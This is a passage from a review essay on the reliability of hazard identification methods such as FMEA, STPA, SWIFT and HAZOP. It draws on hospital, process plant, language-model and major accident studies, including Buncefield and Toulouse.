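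Only the FMEA included an attacker who impersonates a measuring device. It is surprising that a method for analysing component failures would find this by itself. The version of FMEA that Beer used allowed for deliberate threats, and Beer had also co-written a paper on testing security requirements. Either could explain the entry, but we can't tell which because each method had only one analyst.

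The types of hazard found are weak evidence for the expected difference between the methods. Six of the eight hazards found only with FMEA involved component failures, compared with six of the 11 found only with STPA. Two of the STPA hazards involved interactions between components, while none of the FMEA ones did. Sulaman and colleagues sensibly conclude that they can't point to a significant difference in the types found. They found a clearer difference in causes, which the STPA analysis covered in more detail. They attribute this to STPA's keywords, such as "not provided" and "provided too late".

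Sulaman and colleagues classified none of the hazards on either list as human error, and they suggest that the system may not involve much human input. But they also say that a driver who intervenes during automatic braking deactivates the system for that emergency. A driver who pressed the brake pedal too gently might therefore lose the automatic braking, which looks like a hazard that at least one of the analysts should have considered.

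### Two methods in a warfarin clinic

In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) used teams rather than single analysts to compare methods. The teams analysed a London service in which pharmacists monitor patients who take warfarin, a drug that reduces blood clotting. One team used a healthcare version of FMEA, and the other used the structured what-if technique (SWIFT), in which facilitators go through a process asking questions such as "What if the patient list was not obtained?"

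Each team had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, none of whom had used such methods before. Both teams had the same facilitators and worked from the same map of the process. The FMEA workshop took six hours, including lunch, and the SWIFT workshop took two.

The FMEA team listed 72 risks and the SWIFT team 61. Two researchers matched the lists independently but agreed only moderately on what counted as a match, so they added a category for partial matches.

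| | SWIFT | FMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Full match on the other list | 17 | 16 |
| Partial match | 11 | 14 |
| No match | 33 | 42 |
| Total | 61 | 72 |

The overlap is about 14% if only full matches count and 28% if partial matches count too. Potts and colleagues count each partial match as a half and use capture-recapture to estimate that there were 190 risks, about 80 of which neither team found. With the same formula, the estimate is about 150 if partial matches count in full and about 260 if they do not count at all. So the estimate can change by more than 100 risks depending only on how partial matches are counted, and the formula also assumes that the two searches were independent.

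The results don't clearly show the methods' search patterns. For obtaining the list of patients, the SWIFT team found 16 risks and the FMEA team found 8. For scheduling appointments, SWIFT found 5 and FMEA 13, with no full matches. Nothing in the two procedures seems to explain this reversal. The patient list came first, so the SWIFT team may have spent too much of its two hours on it, or the conversations may have gone differently. The teams agreed best on measuring how quickly the blood clots, a fairly narrow task, where each found five risks and four matched.

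The FMEA team gave 12 risks its highest rating and marked them for further analysis. None of the 12 had a full match on the SWIFT list, and seven had no match at all. One of these seven was documenting an incorrect dose. The SWIFT team had listed incorrect entry of the dose in the patient's record, so a more generous judge might have matched the two.

Potts and colleagues conclude that SWIFT was less effective than FMEA, partly because the SWIFT participants did not think it had identified new hazards. But in their table of questionnaire answers, all five SWIFT participants said it had, and four of the five FMEA participants said the same of FMEA. The SWIFT team also identified far more risks per hour, though the FMEA team spent some of its time rating risks.

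Both teams missed some of the same problems. Earlier investigations and interviews at the service had identified communication with family doctors and other services as a key problem, but it was largely absent from both lists. Potts and colleagues attribute this to the shared process map, which covered only the steps that the service controlled. Nobody in either workshop mentioned hygiene or needle injuries, even though the clinic takes blood samples. Using a second method did not uncover these problems because both methods started from the same description of the system.

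### A second method or a second team

In both comparisons, the people changed along with the method. The hospital study of antibiotics in the previous section helps separate the two effects, because both of its teams used FMEA and only the people differed.

| System | What differed | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital antibiotics (Shebl) | Team | 20% |
| Warfarin clinic (Potts and colleagues) | Team and method | 14–28% |
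| Automatic braking (Sulaman and colleagues) | Analyst and method | 37% |

The overlap is no lower in the second and third rows than in the first. It should be lower if a new method added many hazards beyond those that new people would find anyway. These figures therefore give no reason to think that a second method adds more than a second team, although differences in the systems and matching rules could hide a real benefit.

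The chemical and oil industries also get a second opinion by having fresh reviewers examine a finished HAZOP. *Comparing PHA Review Techniques* (2012), a case study presented to American chemical engineers, compared actual HAZOPs from the oil and gas industry with a structured what-if examination using "cold eyes". Its published summary criticizes a "check the box" mentality in hazard reviews and reports that the methods' success rates differed, but gives no figures.

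Any real hazard that such reviewers add proves that the HAZOP missed something, but not that the what-if method is better. The reviewers may find more because they are different people, or because anyone who looks at a plant a second time will notice something new. A fairer test would also give some reviewers a finished what-if study and ask them to carry out a HAZOP.

Much of the favourable evidence for STPA has the same problem. Sulaman and colleagues recount that researchers applied STPA to a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over the ocean, and found 19 safety requirements that were in neither of the two official analysis documents. The result is useful to the procedure's designers, but the count can't show what the official analysts would have added if they had gone second. Sulaman and colleagues also note that people involved in developing STPA had carried out the earlier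 comparisons with methods such as FMEA.

A second method is still worth using when the first has a known gap. FMEA teams consider failures one at a time, so a method that deals with combinations covers something they would otherwise leave out. This follows from the rules of the methods, so it doesn't depend on experiments. Few people seem to use a second method in practice. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* covered 62 studies, of which 49 used a single method and 12 used two.

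### Heuristics and what analysts look at

Suokas examined HAZOP and a method called work safety analysis, and judged that these search procedures are closer to heuristics than to algorithms. Two people can follow a heuristic such as "consider what could reduce the flow" equally well and still write down different causes, because it guides where they look but doesn't determine what they find.

This fits the low overlap between teams and explains why what they find depends so little on the method. In both FMEA and SWIFT, the team considers a step in the clinic's work, then relies on what its members know and happen to think of. Cameron and colleagues similarly list the quality of human imagination among the challenges of using HAZOP and FMEA.

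If Suokas is right, changing what people look at should change what they find, even if they search in the same way. Stålhane and Sindre (2014) tested something close to this in *An Experimental Comparison of System Diagrams and Textual Use Cases* by asking non-experts to identify hazards in a simple control system. Some worked from system diagrams and others from textual use cases, which are written accounts of how people use the system.

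The diagrams worked better than the text for hazards in peripheral equipment, but the text was as good or better for every other kind of hazard. Stålhane and Sindre conclude that the information a format makes prominent may lead an analyst towards some hazards and away from others. The main limitation is that the participants were not experts and the system was simple. A professional team would normally have both a diagram and a description, and might not depend so much on either.

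An earlier experiment of theirs, which Sulaman and colleagues summarise, gave a similar result for methods. Misuse cases, which describe how the use of a system can go wrong, were better for finding failures in users' interactions with the system, and FMEA was better for finding failures in its inner workings. So methods can affect the results when they make people look at different things.

Suokas's description needs qualifying, because parts of these procedures do work like algorithms. STPA's keywords generate a fixed set of questions about each command, much as HAZOP's guide words generate deviations, and this probably helped Sulaman find more detailed causes. Analysts still have to answer the questions heuristically.

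### Experience and training

A heuristic should work better for people who know more. *Improving designers' knowledge of hazards* (Hare, Campbell and colleagues, 2019) tested 20 novice and 20 experienced designers on fictitious construction drawings. The hazards for the test came from published sources and experienced professionals. Half of the designers then used a multimedia training tool about hazards, while the rest could use the internet, and everyone took the test again.

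On the second test, experienced designers who had not used the tool found an average of 15 hazards. Everyone who had not used it averaged 13.1, so the novices in that group must have averaged about 11. Novices who had used the tool averaged 16.4. Experience therefore raised the average by about four hazards, and using the tool raised the novices' average by about five.

Hare and colleagues also report totals of 293 hazards for the novices and 306 for the experienced designers, which suggests that experience made hardly any difference. These totals don't fit the averages, which imply about 275 and 325. The largest gains from the tool came in hazards that it had highlighted, so its benefit is less general than it looks. The novices may have learned to recognise those hazards without becoming better at finding unfamiliar ones.

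Occupation also affected which hazards people noticed. Architects tended to notice open edges, structural openings and trip hazards, while civil engineers noticed piling, temporary works and excavations. In the hospital study, too, people saw the most detail in the work they knew. This suggests that adding someone with a different job to a team may be more useful than adding someone with more years in the same job.

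Even experienced organisations miss hazards. *Safety Hazard Identification on Construction Projects* (Carter and Smith, 2006) examined method statements from three British projects. Contractors use these documents to set out how they will do a job safely. The paper compared the hazards in each method statement with those it should have contained according to current knowledge. The highest levels of hazard identification were 89.9% on a nuclear project, 72.8% on a railway project and 66.5% on a project that combined railway and general construction. At most 6.7% of the method statements contained every hazard they should have.

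These figures are compatible, because a high success rate for single hazards can still produce very few complete lists. Suppose a job has 25 hazards, and the people who write the document have an independent 90% chance of including each one. The chance that they include all 25 is 0.9^25, or about 7%. Real omissions are not independent, and jobs differ in how many hazards they have, but the example shows that a claim to have found every hazard is much stronger than a claim to have found most of them.

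Carter and Smith studied documents, so some workers may have known about hazards that nobody wrote down. But their reference list contained only known hazards, and the documents would have covered a smaller share of a list that also included unknown ones.

### Language models as analysts

One remedy Suokas proposed in 1985 was to develop expert systems, computer programs that apply specialists' knowledge. Researchers have now tried something similar with large language models, which can go through hundreds of guide words and components, a task that tires human analysts.

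Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models, including GPT-4o, the same plant diagram and compared the resulting worksheets with one that experts had prepared. All four models scored above 86% for similarity, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. The model that wrote the most scenarios, a version of Gemini, averaged 34 per worksheet, of which at most about 13 would have been valid.

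Much stronger models have come out since, so the low validity rates are mainly of historical interest. The gap between similarity and validity still matters, because a worksheet can resemble an expert's by using the same equipment names, deviations and stock phrases while listing causes and consequences that make no sense for that plant. A similarity score also doesn't show which valid hazards only the experts found and which only the model found, and this is the most useful information.

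Other early results were more encouraging. *Safety analysis in the era of large language models* describes using ChatGPT to carry out STPA on an automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand. The researchers considered ChatGPT too unreliable to work without people, but thought that with careful design it could outperform human experts. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) report that models completed STPA tasks with high accuracy when checked against real analyses by engineers and researchers. But completing a task within an analysis is easier than an open search, because someone has already decided what the analysis should cover.

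The largest test so far has a similar limitation. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 cases from industrial car projects and tested nine language models, including GPT-5.5, on 1,000 of them. Every case concerned the same malfunction, in which a car produces unintended drive force. The models were given this malfunction and a driving situation, and had to describe the dangerous event, the resulting harm and the people at risk. Another language model scored their answers from 0 to 1 against the engineers' answers.

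When the models had worked examples to follow and did not have to write out their reasoning, they named the people at risk almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.95. Their best score for correctly describing the chain of events in that situation was only 0.2. Wu and colleagues nevertheless write that the models generally did well at generating hazardous events, which is hard to reconcile with this score. In their error analysis, the main problem was that the models left out details of the situation that were critical to the hazard.

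The models were also poor at rating risk. The best put 53% of cases in the right class. Asking the models to write out their reasoning first increased the share of higher-risk cases they wrongly put in the lowest class, which requires no special safety measures, from 15% to 41%. A team that used these ratings to decide which hazards to pursue could discard serious hazards after finding them.

Two engineers who reviewed the reference answers for this test agreed about 90% of the time. This is far higher than the overlap between independent hazard lists, probably because the engineers were judging existing answers. The 90% figure does not measure how consistently engineers would identify hazards from scratch.

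Language models' results can also vary between runs. The consultancy SynergenOG summarises a 2026 pilot study in the journal *Safety Science* that tested models on safety-critical scenarios in three runs. The hazard identification scores shifted between runs, and the models' reasoning about causes was poor and unpredictable. These results weaken the hope that a computer could turn hazard identification into an algorithm. But extra runs take little effort, and an analyst can combine the lists and check the entries that appear only once.

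Evidence from medical research suggests that several models should not be treated as several independent teams. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models and human experts identified the limitations of papers on microbes and cancer. The experts generally found different, complementary limitations, while the models tended to emphasise the same ones as each other. Each model also tended to combine points from several experts.

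Hazard analysis may differ, but if it follows the same pattern, a model would be a good addition to a human team and a second model would add much less. Close agreement between two models would then be weak evidence that they had found all the hazards, as would close agreement between two teams with the same training.

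## Predicted hazards checked against recorded incidents

Two teams, or two language models, can overlook the same hazard and still produce lists that agree, but an incident can reveal the omission. To measure the validity of a finished analysis, researchers collect incident reports from the same system or similar ones and count how many of the incidents the analysts had listed.

The count depends on how strictly someone matches the entries, as it does when comparing two hazard lists. It also depends on which incidents are within the scope of the analysis, and on whether ten similar incidents count as ten or as one. Testing whether the analysts could foresee trouble requires incidents that happened after the analysis, because earlier ones only test whether they knew about, or could imagine, things that had already gone wrong.

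### Twenty-two incidents with two antibiotics

Shebl and colleagues did this check for two hospital teams that had used FMEA to study vancomycin and gentamicin. The teams met in 2009, and the check used past incidents, recorded in the trust's database from January 2006 to January 2009. The researchers retrieved 52 incidents but kept only 22. Among others, they excluded incidents involving children, dialysis patients and continuous infusion, which the teams had not discussed.

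Thirteen of the 22 incidents (59%) were of types that the teams had listed. Of the other nine, seven were omitted doses, the failure that staff reported most often, and two were drugs prescribed by the wrong route.

It is odd that 14 professionals missed omitted doses, because a HAZOP team would have found them almost automatically by combining the guide word "no" with "dose". The first of STPA's four categories, a needed command that nobody gives, also covers omitted doses. In an FMEA, somebody has to think of them without such a prompt.

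The teams' understanding of the process does not seem to have been the problem. One of the researchers shadowed pharmacists on the wards for two weeks, spent two days in the laboratories and drew a separate flowchart, which had the same main steps as the teams' flowcharts.

Validity would have risen from 59% to 91% (20 out of 22) if either team had added one entry, "dose not given". The 59% also depends on how strictly the researchers matched incidents to entries. One team had listed giving the drug by the wrong route, which is close to prescribing it by the wrong route, and both had listed giving a dose at the wrong time.

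| Matching rule | Incidents matched | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 13 of 22 | 59% |
| Wrong route prescribed also matches wrong route given | 15 of 22 | 68% |
| Omitted dose also matches dose at the wrong time | 22 of 22 | 100% |

The published rule seems the most sensible, since a nurse manager who reads "dose at the wrong time" may not think of doses that patients never receive. But a researcher who wanted to defend the teams could reach 100% without inventing anything. The sample is also small, with only 22 incidents. Even if they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 39% to 77%.

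The teams' own lists provide a second estimate. Each had 50 entries and they shared 17, so the capture-recapture formula gives a total of 50 × 50 ÷ 17, or about 147 failures. Together the teams found 83, or 56%. This is close to 59%, but that may well be luck, since one extra line would have changed the second figure substantially. Both percentages are for the two lists combined. A hospital with only one of the teams could not have matched more incidents and might have matched fewer.

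### Who reports what

The incident database is itself incomplete. Shebl and colleagues cite research in which hospital reporting systems recorded only about 6% of the adverse events that reviewers found in patients' records. Reporting rates also seem to differ between types of error. Nurses estimate that staff report between 25% and 63% of medication errors, but another study found that spontaneous reports identified only 1% of prescribing errors.

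Suppose a hospital has 100 prescribing errors and 20 errors in giving drugs, and the nurses' estimates are right for the second kind. The database would then contain one report of a prescribing error and 5 to 13 reports of errors in giving drugs. So omitted doses may top the list partly because staff notice and report them more readily than other failures.

Under-reporting also makes it harder to compare frequencies. The teams expected most of the failures they listed to happen at least once a month, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. The teams may have been too pessimistic, but if most incidents go unreported, their estimates may have been closer to the truth than those in the database.

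As another check, the researchers showed the results to the 56 professionals who had been invited to join the teams but had not taken part. After three weeks of reminders, only three had commented, all of them senior doctors. One questioned the scoring scales and one had nothing to add. The third pointed out that the teams had missed important failures, such as those in checking for allergies and recording the patient's weight and age.

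None of the nine unmatched incidents was of these kinds, so one reader found gaps that three years of incident reports had not revealed. Three replies are far too few to estimate how many more gaps the other 53 people would have found, but the result suggests that outside readers and incident reports complement each other.

Shebl and colleagues recommend giving FMEA teams audits and incident reports. This would probably have put omitted doses on the list, but nobody could then use the same reports to test how complete the list was. A hospital could instead give the team older reports and keep the most recent year's for the test.

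### Incidents at process plants

Suokas and Pyy tested methods of identifying hazards rather than finished lists of hazards. They collected 51 descriptions of disturbances and accidents at seven Finnish process plants and added 18 from the FACTS data bank. For each method, they then judged which of these incidents' contributing factors analysts would have identified by applying the method to the whole plant.

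The four methods they considered were HAZOP, FMEA, action error analysis, and the management oversight and risk tree. In action error analysis, analysts go through an operating procedure and work out what would happen if the operator got each step wrong. The management oversight and risk tree is a branching set of questions, including some about how managers supervise the work.

| Where the contributing factor lay | Validity |
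|---|---|
| Physical equipment | 66% |
| Human actions | 49% |
| Management and information | 33% |
| All | 55% |

These percentages are shares of contributing factors, and an incident can have several. If an accident needs three factors to coincide, and analysts have an independent 55% chance of finding each, they have a 91% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.45³) but only a 17% chance of finding all three (0.55³). A 55% chance is fairly reassuring if removing any one factor would prevent the accident. It is much less reassuring if the designers need to know all three factors to see the danger, or if a missed factor can combine with others to cause a different accident.

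The hardest factors to identify were maintenance errors, design errors and misdiagnosis of the state of the process. In the tank example, a HAZOP team can easily note that the level sensor may read too low. But whether an operator would trust the sensor and keep filling a full tank depends on the other displays, the alarms and the operator's training, and a drawing of the pipes shows little about these. Design errors are hard to identify because the team uses the design documents as its guide to how the plant should work.

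Suokas and Pyy expected the methods to cover management and information mostly in general terms. This makes even the 33% figure a little doubtful, because vague entries are easy to match to recorded incidents.

Suokas and Pyy knew what had gone wrong before they judged whether a method would have found it. Causes seem easier to foresee in hindsight, so their figures are probably higher than real teams would achieve. But a real team may include someone who remembers a similar incident and lists it without help from the method.

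To address these gaps, they recommended that plants add detailed analyses of important human activities, that researchers develop methods for dealing with misdiagnosis, and that companies systematically collect operating experience to supplement what analysts had found during design.

### Why HAZOP scored 89% and 71%

Suokas's earlier evaluation of HAZOP found 89% coverage and 71% validity, according to Caseley and colleagues. The two figures can differ because coverage leaves out anything that a HAZOP is not meant to find, whereas accidents can have causes outside that scope.

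This difference in scope could explain the whole gap. Suppose accident reports contain 100 contributing factors, 20 of which are outside the scope of a HAZOP. If the HAZOP found 89% of the other 80, it would have found 71 of the 100, a validity of 71%.

But we can't tell from the two figures whether this happened. Comparing HAZOP with other methods may also have made it look better than it was. A hazard that all the analysts missed because of the same faulty drawing would not be in the denominator for coverage, but it could still appear in an accident report.

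A company that checks its HAZOP against another desk study should therefore expect a higher score than if it checked against recorded accidents. Caseley and colleagues suggest that finding 85% or 86% of hazards early in a project may be realistic. Their evidence comes from comparing two contractors' lists, so it is more comparable to the 89% than to the 71%.

Averages can also hide poor coverage of part of a system. In one of Suokas's cases, the analysis missed over 40% of the hazards in one subsystem. Some omissions also matter more than others, so Suokas assessed their importance by the number of accidents and days of absence from work. Two lists can have the same validity even if one misses three causes of minor cuts and the other misses three causes of broken bones, which will lead to far more days off work.

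### A distillation unit from drawings to start-up

Accidents can take years to accumulate, but a plant's first start-up provides some evidence much sooner. *Risk analysis of a distillation unit* (Taylor, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) followed a unit at the Danish company Grindsted Products from its early drawings to its commissioning in November 1980. The unit separated methanol, which is poisonous and highly flammable, from another product. The analysts included the engineer in charge of the design, so they could change the plant during the analysis.

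They began with a HAZOP, which led to 12 changes to the plant. An action error analysis led to 23 more, although the list of changes marks two of these as deleted. They then spent 20 minutes going through a checklist based on about 2,000 accidents, which revealed one more hazard. Finally, they inspected the plant before and during commissioning.

About 200 significant hazards could have been identified from the diagrams. The HAZOP and the action error analysis together found 99% of them, and the accident checklist raised this to 99.5%. Commissioning then revealed about 20 hazards that could not have been identified from the diagrams, which reduced the completeness of the desk analyses to about 90%.

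Ninety per cent is much better than the results for the hospital teams or the Finnish plants, but it is easier to achieve because Taylor and colleagues assume they had found every hazard by the end of commissioning. They call the work a "Half Term Report" and say that only several years of operation will show how successful it was. If another 50 hazards were found in those years, completeness would fall to about 74% (200 ÷ 270).

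The reasons for the omissions are more informative than the percentage. The HAZOP team did not have the operating procedures, so it overlooked many cases in which an operator opened a valve by mistake or left one open after the previous step. Such errors matter a great deal in a batch plant, where the correct valve positions change from one step to the next. The HAZOP forms also did not account for equipment height, and the team missed that methanol could run back down a pipe and escape through a pump.

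Other problems did not show on any drawing. Someone had installed a mixing valve the wrong way round, and several engineers examined it without noticing the mistake because it looked correct. The drains on the steam jacket would have sent hot water onto a neighbouring pipe and splashed the operator. A weighing machine stopped the filling of a waste drum at 100 kg, but its pointer then drifted to 107 kg, and the operator could press the button again and overfill the drum.

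The most alarming discovery was that a single fault in the control system could open the bottom valve of the distillation kettle at any time and release boiling methanol. The analysts had noticed this problem earlier in general terms, but they worded the action sheet ambiguously. They made some changes that reduced the danger, but nobody checked whether the changes had removed it. This would probably count as a success in a tally of listed hazards, even though the hazard was still there a few days before the plant was due to start.

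The team also identified, but misjudged, the hazard of a condenser freezing and blocking. They decided that it was not serious, partly because they expected the cooling water to be warmer than it was. Blockages were more frequent than they expected.

Taylor and colleagues thought automation might reduce the number of causes teams leave out of their tables. In Finland, *A comparison of automatic fault tree construction* (1985) compared a HAZOP with a program that built fault trees. The program identified some causes more accurately but missed deviations, mainly because its models of the components were incomplete. The people who wrote the models had to know what could go wrong with each component, so automation moved part of the completeness problem from the worksheet into the software.

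In 2017, Taylor's *Automated HAZOP revisited* reviewed more than 30 years of work with automated HAZOP programs, including several full-scale validation studies. Automated methods had still not replaced the manual HAZOP, and Taylor favours using the two together.

### Processes that nobody analysed

These checks all concern real or hypothetical analyses of a system, but many systems are never analysed. Färlin‐Helin, Narsakka and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, introduced FMEA in the children's department of a Finnish university hospital. Staff proposed 19 topics, but teams completed only eight assessments. Of the other 11, seven fell through because participants had no time, three because the person responsible thought an FMEA unnecessary, and one because the unit, though interested, could not find a suitable process.

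In the antibiotics study, the FMEA covered 59% of the incidents in its process. If each of the department's eight completed FMEAs did the same, and incidents were spread evenly across the 19 topics, the department's lists would cover about a quarter of all its incidents (8 ÷ 19 × 59%). The real figure could be higher if staff chose the most dangerous processes, but they chose only one of the eight because of reported adverse events.

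The lists were also short. The eight teams identified 59 failures, about seven per process, whereas each of the antibiotics teams identified 50 in a single process. The Finnish teams had three to six members and spent two to four hours on each process, while each antibiotics team spent six hours. Some of their processes were probably simpler than the antibiotics process. Färlin‐Helin and colleagues did not check the lists against incidents, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from missed failures.

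Such a check would have been difficult anyway, because seven of the eight processes were new or had recently changed. Old incident reports contain little information about what can go wrong with a new patient record system, and new reports take time to accumulate.

### What incident records leave out

A check against incidents can make a good analysis look poor. Suppose a plant has 100 hazards, the team lists 80 of them, and the designers then remove 60 of those 80. The team had listed 20 of the 40 hazards that remain. If each remaining hazard is equally likely to cause an incident, validity will be about 50%, even though the team listed 80% of the original hazards.

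The check can also make a poor analysis look good. A team can raise an analysis's validity by listing every remote possibility, because the absence of an incident doesn't prove that listing a hazard was unnecessary. Taylor and colleagues therefore also measured discrimination, the share of listed hazards that still appeared significant once the plant had been built, and put it at about 90%.

Incident reports also reflect what the people who wrote them thought worth investigating. If investigators stop once they have found an operator's mistake, their report leaves out the management decisions behind it, and a hazard analysis that ignored management scores no worse when checked against that report.

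Frequent, minor events are the easiest to collect. In the antibiotics study, staff rated every matched incident as causing no harm or minor harm, while the teams rated most of the corresponding failures as considerably more severe. The teams may have exaggerated the severity, or the patients may have been lucky. Twenty-two incidents are too few to show much about a failure that kills one patient in many thousands.

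The problem is worse for a single plant. An event that happens on average once in 1,000 years has about a 1% chance of appearing in ten years of the plant's records, so a company that relied on those records would have about a 99% chance of not discovering that the event was missing from its list. Pooling the records of 100 similar plants raises the chance that the event appears to about 63%, but the plants will differ in ways that make it harder to say which incidents each analysis should have foreseen.

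## Accidents traced to hazards that were missed

Investigators may spend years on one large explosion, and they usually read the operator's earlier hazard analysis. If the explosion is missing from it, the accident looks like proof that the search for hazards failed. In *HAZOP*, Pasman and Rogers call the identification of accident scenarios an Achilles heel of risk assessment, and write that many accidents followed scenarios nobody had thought of in the earlier analysis. They don't say how many, and it is not obvious which accidents should count.

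Suppose the tank in the earlier HAZOP example overflows because liquid entered it through a cross-connection with another system. The analysis could have gone wrong in three ways:

- nobody thought of the cross-connection;
- someone thought of it but judged that it was not credible;
- the team listed it, but someone closed the entry wrongly or nobody dealt with it.

People may call the cross-connection a "missed hazard" even when a team had thought of it. A more thorough search would help only if nobody had. A team that dismissed it needed better evidence about how likely or how serious it was, and a team that listed it needed someone to follow it up.

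### What the accident series count

The Chemical Safety Board's *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002) covers 167 serious incidents in the United States between January 1980 and June 2001 in which chemical reactions got out of control. Forty-eight of them killed a total of 108 people. The Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, had information about causes for only 37 of the 167 incidents.

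| Cause | Incidents | Share of the 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate procedures for storing or handling chemicals | 17 | 46% |
| Inadequate hazard evaluation | 16 | 43% |
| Inadequate hazard identification | 9 | 24% |
| Previously unknown hazard | 1 | 3% |

An incident can appear in more than one row. The rows for inadequate identification and inadequate evaluation add up to 25, and the Board reports that over 60% of the 37 incidents, so at least 23, involved at least one of these problems. At most two incidents can therefore be in both rows. Inadequate evaluation was clearly the more common problem.

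Two of the Board's cases illustrate the difference. At a BP Amoco plastics plant in Georgia in 2001, workers discarded molten plastic into a waste vessel during an aborted start-up. The outer layer hardened and blocked the vents, while the core kept decomposing and giving off gas. The vessel failed as workers tried to open its cover, killing three people. The company did not know that the plastic could react in this way, and the Board blamed inadequate hazard identification during process development.

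Concept Sciences, a company in Pennsylvania, knew that hydroxylamine was hazardous but did not evaluate the hazard adequately. In 1999, the company was distilling its first full-scale batch when the hydroxylamine exploded, killing five people. The last recorded concentration in the tank was 86%, and researchers have shown that hydroxylamine can explode at about 85%. A longer list of hazards would probably not have prevented this accident.

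Over 90% of the 167 incidents involved hazards that the published literature already described. The companies that the Board surveyed generally did not use the reference books and software where they could have found such hazards.

The standard instability ratings also gave little warning. About 60% of the incidents involved chemicals that the National Fire Protection Association had not rated for instability or had given its lowest rating. Only about 10% involved chemicals with one of the two highest ratings. The ratings mostly describe a chemical on its own, but 36% of the incidents happened because incompatible chemicals came into contact. A company could therefore check every chemical against the ratings and still miss a dangerous combination.

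The list behind the ratings covered only 325 substances, so most chemicals in use had no rating, and companies probably take more care with those rated high. The accidents are therefore not evidence that chemicals with low ratings are more dangerous. In many comparisons drawn from accident series, as in this one, precautions influence which accidents happen.

*Oversights and omissions in process hazard analyses* (Kaszniak, 2010) uses the Board's investigations to show how companies misapply hazard analysis and so leave hazards "undetected or unappreciated". Later reviews of American accidents seem to disagree about how much this matters. *Process Safety Incidents* (Baybutt, 2016) examines 80 incidents, 68 of them investigated by the Board, and reports deficiencies in every case in which a company had carried out a hazard analysis. Some analyses had not identified the incident, and some relied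 on safeguards that were too general. *From Reports to Insights* (Al-Douri, Farmer and colleagues, 2026) reviews 81 incidents from 2020 to 2025 that the Board had summarised but not fully investigated, and found none in which hazard analysis was the primary factor.

The results of 100% and 0% are compatible because the reviewers asked different questions. Baybutt asked whether anything was wrong with the analysis. After an accident, the answer is almost bound to be yes, because an analysis that listed the scenario and led to adequate protection would probably have prevented the accident. The 100% may also cover fewer analyses than it seems, because only 28 of the 68 incidents fell under the federal rule that requires companies to do these analyses.

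Al-Douri and colleagues defined the primary factor as the one that led directly to the incident. They found that it was a failure of equipment integrity in 22 incidents and a human or organisational failure in 19. A corroded pipe can lead directly to a leak, but a poor hazard analysis can only leave the pipe without protection, so it will rarely count as a primary factor. They did record poor hazard analysis as a secondary factor in some incidents.

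A ranking can also leave out hazard analysis because of how factors are scored. In *Factors contributing to US chemical plant process safety incidents*, Wang, Henriksen and colleagues (2021) ranked nine factors that contributed to 79 incidents. Design came first and everyday awareness of hazards seventh, while formal hazard analysis was not on the list. But a factor scored points only if it was among the five most common in at least one of three overlapping groups of incidents, so hazard analysis could have come sixth in every group and scored nothing. According to Wang and colleagues, Fyffe and colleagues did find hazard analysis among the common factors when they studied 60 of the Board's investigations.

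None of these series gives the share of accidents that came from hazards nobody had identified. The Board's 24% comes closest, but it covers fewer than a quarter of the incidents, and the underlying reports used inconsistent methods to find root causes.

### Buncefield and Toulouse

Individual accidents give a better idea of what the analysts knew. In *Lessons Learned from Toulouse and Buncefield Disasters*, Paltrinieri, Dechy and colleagues (2012) studied two accidents that the sites' safety reports had not covered. They call such scenarios "atypical". European law required both sites to have safety reports that systematically identified possible accidents. Planners also used the worst cases in these reports to decide how close to the sites people could build.

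At the Buncefield oil depot in England, a petrol tank overflowed early on a Sunday morning in December 2005. The petrol formed a large cloud of vapour that spread beyond the site and exploded. Nobody died, partly because the businesses nearby were almost empty, but the damage came to about £1 billion. The depot's safety report had considered a large pool of burning petrol the worst credible accident.

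According to a doctoral thesis by Paltrinieri, people had initially considered a vapour cloud explosion at Buncefield, but from the loading of road tankers rather than from a storage tank. Neither the industry nor the authorities thought that an overflowing tank was likely enough to cause such an explosion. Buncefield is therefore mainly a case of a hazard that someone judged not credible.

They had some evidence to the contrary. The thesis lists seven earlier vapour cloud explosions after petrol escaped at oil depots, starting with one in Houston in 1962. Four of them, in Newark, Naples, Jacksonville and Laem Chabang, happened after a storage tank was overfilled. Overfilling was not especially rare. It happened in an estimated one in every 3,300 filling operations, so a depot that filled a tank twice a day would overfill one about every four and a half years.

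The people who dismissed the explosion may still have been right that it was unlikely at Buncefield. If the world had 10,000 similar depots and one exploded every five years, the chance at any particular depot would be only 1 in 50,000 a year. This might be a reason to rank the explosion below other hazards, but it is a poor reason to leave it out of a report meant to describe the worst case.

The analysts also misjudged the consequences. They did not know that the tank's design made overflowing petrol fall in a cascade of droplets, which evaporated more easily than a pool would have. They also expected a cloud in the open air to burn as a flash fire rather than explode. A HAZOP team could have written "tank overflows" on its worksheet without knowing how severe the overflow could be.

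In September 2001, a warehouse of ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertiliser factory close to Toulouse, killing 30 people and damaging 27,000 houses. The warehouse held off-specification material that the company planned to recycle. The safety report covered a fire there, while the land-use and emergency plans were based mainly on releases of toxic gases such as ammonia and chlorine.

The fertiliser industry's guideline ruled out an explosion, so separate teams that followed it would probably all have left explosions out of their analyses. Ammonium nitrate had caused terrible explosions before, including one that killed 450 people at Oppau in Germany in 1921. But there had been no notable explosion since the mid-1950s, and the earlier ones had involved contamination or confinement that companies did not expect in a well-run warehouse. People came to believe the problem was solved. Toulouse,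 like Buncefield, was mainly a case of people dismissing a known hazard, although the analysts don't seem to have considered that off-specification material could explode without confinement.

Paltrinieri calls both accidents "unknown knowns", meaning that people had records of similar events but were not aware of what they knew. The term fits an analyst who never looked at the records, but it fits less well when someone considered an explosion and rejected it, because that person needed to be convinced to take the records seriously more than to be reminded that they existed.

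The thesis also reports that Paltrinieri applied an established method to both sites after the accidents. The method builds diagrams of causes and consequences from generic lists for each type of equipment and substance. Although the analyst already knew what had happened, the method identified neither accident, and Paltrinieri had to add the missing branches by hand. This is stronger evidence against the method than most accidents provide, because carelessness by the original team cannot explain the omission.

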